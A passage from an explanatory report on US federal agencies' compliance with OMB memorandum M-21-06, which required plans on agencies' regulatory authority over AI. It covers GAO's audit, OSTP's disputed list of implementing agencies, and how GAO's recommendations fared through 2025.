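Homeland Security had created a working group but had not said when it would finish. Transportation was furthest along, with a plan already in interagency review, but it had no completion date either. Both departments were more than two years late by then.

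### OSTP's unannounced list

OSTP told GAO that it had designated 14 of the 23 agencies as implementing agencies: the six that acknowledged having authority over AI applications, six other departments (Commerce, Education, Energy, State, the Treasury and VA), NASA and the National Science Foundation. OSTP may also have designated the Defense Department, which GAO left out of the audit because it had recently reported on that department's AI work separately.

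In a June 2023 interview, OSTP officials said that every agency with a representative on the Select Committee on AI was an implementing agency and should have known it. But they said that OSTP had not notified each agency, and that if any had received a notice, there was no record of it.

The agencies' answers to GAO suggest that some had not learned of OSTP's designations. Two said they did not know whether OSTP had designated them. Another said it was "likely" an implementing agency, and a fourth said it "appears to be" one.

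GAO recommended that OSTP send out a list of the agencies that had to carry out M-21-06. OSTP's legal counsel rejected the recommendation in an email of 9 November 2023, arguing that the implementing agencies were the members of the Select Committee and that OSTP had told the members who was on it. The counsel added that the AI Leadership Order did not require OSTP to tell agencies that they had been designated.

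GAO conceded the last point. It replied that the order describes implementing agencies by what they do, "as determined by the co-chairs", and that agencies can't be expected to know what the co-chairs decided unless someone tells them. It also cited the federal standards for internal control, under which offices should communicate the information that others need to do their work.

GAO's argument is stronger. OSTP was right that the order doesn't require notice, but notifying the 14 agencies would have taken only one email. The order also doesn't equate committee members with implementing agencies. A department's representative could have attended every meeting of a committee concerned mainly with research without learning that membership obliged the department's lawyers to review its statutes.

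The email's likely effect is less clear. None of the four departments without a plan gave uncertainty about the requirement's status as the reason. A notice from OSTP would not have given Interior more staff, and Transportation was already writing its plan. A notice might have helped more in early 2021, when agencies were deciding whether to start.

GAO also asked OSTP for more than the 14 names. It recommended that OSTP identify implementing agencies "with regulatory authorities over AI", which would mean deciding whether the Treasury, for example, had such authority. The AI Leadership Order had left that decision to each agency's own review. GAO later described the remedy more simply, as informing agencies that they were implementing agencies.

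### Reconciling the counts

The Stanford and GAO results look contradictory because the two studies covered different agencies and used different standards of evidence. The third count below comes from comparing the 14 agencies that OSTP named with the plans that the Stanford researchers found, and does not appear in either study.

| Agencies counted | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
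| 41 that Lawrence and colleagues judged probably covered | Plan published on OMB's template by November 2022 | 5 of 41 (12 percent) |
| 6 implementing agencies that told GAO they had authority over AI applications | Plan in place by September 2023, published or not | 2 of 6 (33 percent) |
| 14 that OSTP said it had designated | Plan published by November 2022 | 3 of 14 (21 percent): Energy, HHS and VA |

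HHS is the only agency that succeeds on all three counts. The other four agencies that had published plans (EPA, VA, Energy and USAID) told GAO that they had no regulatory authority over AI applications. Most of the agencies that acknowledged having such authority had not published a plan.

GAO's figure is probably the best measure of how well agencies complied once they accepted that the duty applied to them. It overstates compliance across the whole government, because an agency could exclude itself from the count by reporting that it had no authority.

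### Agencies that reported no authority

Sixteen of the 23 agencies did that, and GAO seems to have accepted their answers. Some of the answers are hard to believe. The Commerce Department said it had no regulatory authority over AI applications, yet in January 2020 it had restricted exports of certain software that uses neural networks to analyse geospatial images. The Treasury gave the same answer, although its Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks and examines the models they use to make loans.

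Because GAO accepted these answers, agencies perversely fared better by denying that they had authority. Agriculture, Homeland Security, Interior and Transportation acknowledged having authority but no plan, and GAO publicly recommended that each fix the problem. It made no recommendation about M-21-06 to Commerce or the Treasury, which denied having authority.

GAO was also inconsistent about agencies that filed a plan despite reporting no authority. Its table of results credits Energy and USAID with fully meeting this requirement, though a note to the table lists both among the agencies without authority. VA and EPA were in the same position, but the table marks the requirement as not applicable to them.

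One passage in GAO's final report refers to "eight agencies", although the rest of the discussion covers six. Late editing probably explains the mismatch. USAID commented on a draft that it was not a regulatory authority for AI, and GAO says it updated the report in response. The extra two agencies are probably Energy and USAID, in which case GAO would have reported in the draft that four of eight agencies had a plan.

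The count omits the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It covers 22 of the 23 agencies, six with authority and 16 without. GAO describes the commission as exempt, but the exemption it cites is from Executive Order 13960, which requires the inventories. Because the commission is an independent regulator, its position under the AI Leadership Order was unclear, and GAO did not resolve the question.

GAO was also lenient with OMB. It gave OMB full credit for issuing M-21-06 and did not recommend that it follow up on missing plans or publish the ones it had received. Agencies were supposed to send their plans to OMB, so its records could have settled much of the disagreement about who had filed.

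### What became of the recommendations

GAO made 35 recommendations in the audit, five of them about M-21-06. Agriculture, Homeland Security, Interior and Transportation agreed to review their authorities and submit a plan to OMB. The table lists their promises, taken from the audit and GAO's later updates, and the results as of July 2025.

| No. | Agency | Completion date it gave | Status in July 2025 |
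|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | OSTP | None; it disagreed | Not carried out |
| 8 | Agriculture | 1 December 2024 | Not carried out |
| 17 | Homeland Security | 31 July 2024, then 31 December 2024 | Not carried out |
| 20 | Interior | 1 December 2024 | Not carried out |
| 24 | Transportation | None | Carried out |

Transportation submitted its plan to OMB in April 2024, almost three years after the deadline. GAO checked the department's evidence, closed the recommendation and wrote that the department had taken steps to increase its transparency with the public. Submitting a plan to OMB doesn't by itself increase that transparency. M-21-06 also required agencies to post their plans, but GAO recommended only that they submit them, so a department could satisfy GAO without publishing its plan.

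At least seven agencies had now produced a plan of some kind: Transportation, Justice and the five that the Stanford researchers found. They included three of the six agencies that acknowledged having authority.

The other three departments missed their own target dates. Interior's May 2024 update suggests that the department was still unsure what OMB wanted, because it planned to identify the authorities most relevant to its own "implementation and usage of AI". GAO had made no recommendation to Commerce about M-21-06, but it reported that Commerce would review its AI inventory to "ensure consistency with M-21-06". That memorandum does not deal with inventories, so either Commerce or GAO had confused it with another one.

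Homeland Security had said it would use President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 to meet OMB's requirements for the plan. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, three weeks after the department's second target date.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a September report on federal AI requirements, says that agencies had carried out four of the 35 recommendations by July 2025, 19 months after GAO made them. Of the five about M-21-06, only the one calling for Transportation's plan had been carried out. That is few, but agencies often take years to carry out GAO's recommendations. GAO reported in November 2024 that agencies across the government had carried out 70 percent of the recommendations it had made four years before.

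The recommendation to OSTP briefly gained a higher profile in August 2024, when GAO made it a priority, a label for recommendations that could significantly improve how the government works. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2024), a letter to then-director of OSTP Arati Prabhakar, warned that the government's AI efforts "could be hindered" until OSTP told agencies where they stood. FedScoop's *OSTP, GAO still differ on informing agencies of implementing status on AI* reported that OSTP still disagreed.

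GAO removed the label ten months later. *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025), GAO's letter to Prabhakar's successor, Michael Kratsios, attributed the change to GAO's "assessment of the current priority" and gave no further reason. The letter said GAO still wanted OSTP to carry out the recommendation.

GAO's next annual letter, *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), reports that OSTP had ten open recommendations in June 2026. It discusses the high-priority ones, on subjects such as quantum computing and research security, and does not mention the AI list. July 2025 is therefore the last date for which GAO's reports clearly show that OSTP had not acted on the list.

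### Does M-21-06 still apply?

M-21-06 appears to still be in force, although it sets no future deadlines for agencies. The strongest evidence is GAO's September 2025 report, which reviewed M-21-06 along with other guidance and described the AI Leadership Order as still in effect. OMB issued two new AI memoranda in April 2025, but they replaced 2024 memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. They did not replace M-21-06, which covers private-sector AI.

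GAO's 2025 report also lists 94 AI requirements that were current in July 2025, and the Agency AI Plan is not one of them. The list even includes a duty to advise the defunct National Council for the American Worker, because the AI Leadership Order created that duty. GAO probably left the plan out because the list covers only requirements with ongoing or future deliverables, and OMB had set a single deadline in 2021. Agriculture, Homeland Security and Interior therefore had an open GAO recommendation to file a plan that GAO no longer counted as a current requirement.

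In September 2025 the White House sought part of this information another way, when OSTP asked businesses and the public which federal rules and procedures hinder AI. In the fourth field of OMB's template, agencies had to list similar regulatory barriers after consulting outsiders. Asking companies directly is probably quicker than waiting for agencies to ask them, and companies have good reason to answer.

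Companies have much less reason to answer the first field, which asked for the statutes that let an agency regulate AI. A company that sells tenant-screening software may complain about a rule that slows it down, but it is unlikely to list unused powers that could apply to its product. Agencies' own lawyers are better placed to provide that list. Neither OSTP's request nor the 51 current requirements that GAO found for agencies generally replaced the lawyers' review. Those requirements mostly concern agencies' own use of AI, their purchases and their research.

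### Congress and the missing plans

GAO started the audit on its own authority and addressed the result to 25 members of Congress, including the leaders of the Senate's homeland security committee. In its August 2024 letter to OSTP, GAO also explained that Congress could put pressure on the office by holding hearings on its progress, writing the recommendations into law or withholding money.

Congress had already written the AI use case inventories into law, but it did not do the same for the Agency AI Plans. GAO's 2025 report covers five AI laws, and none of the ongoing duties it lists from them requires an agency to report its powers over private AI.
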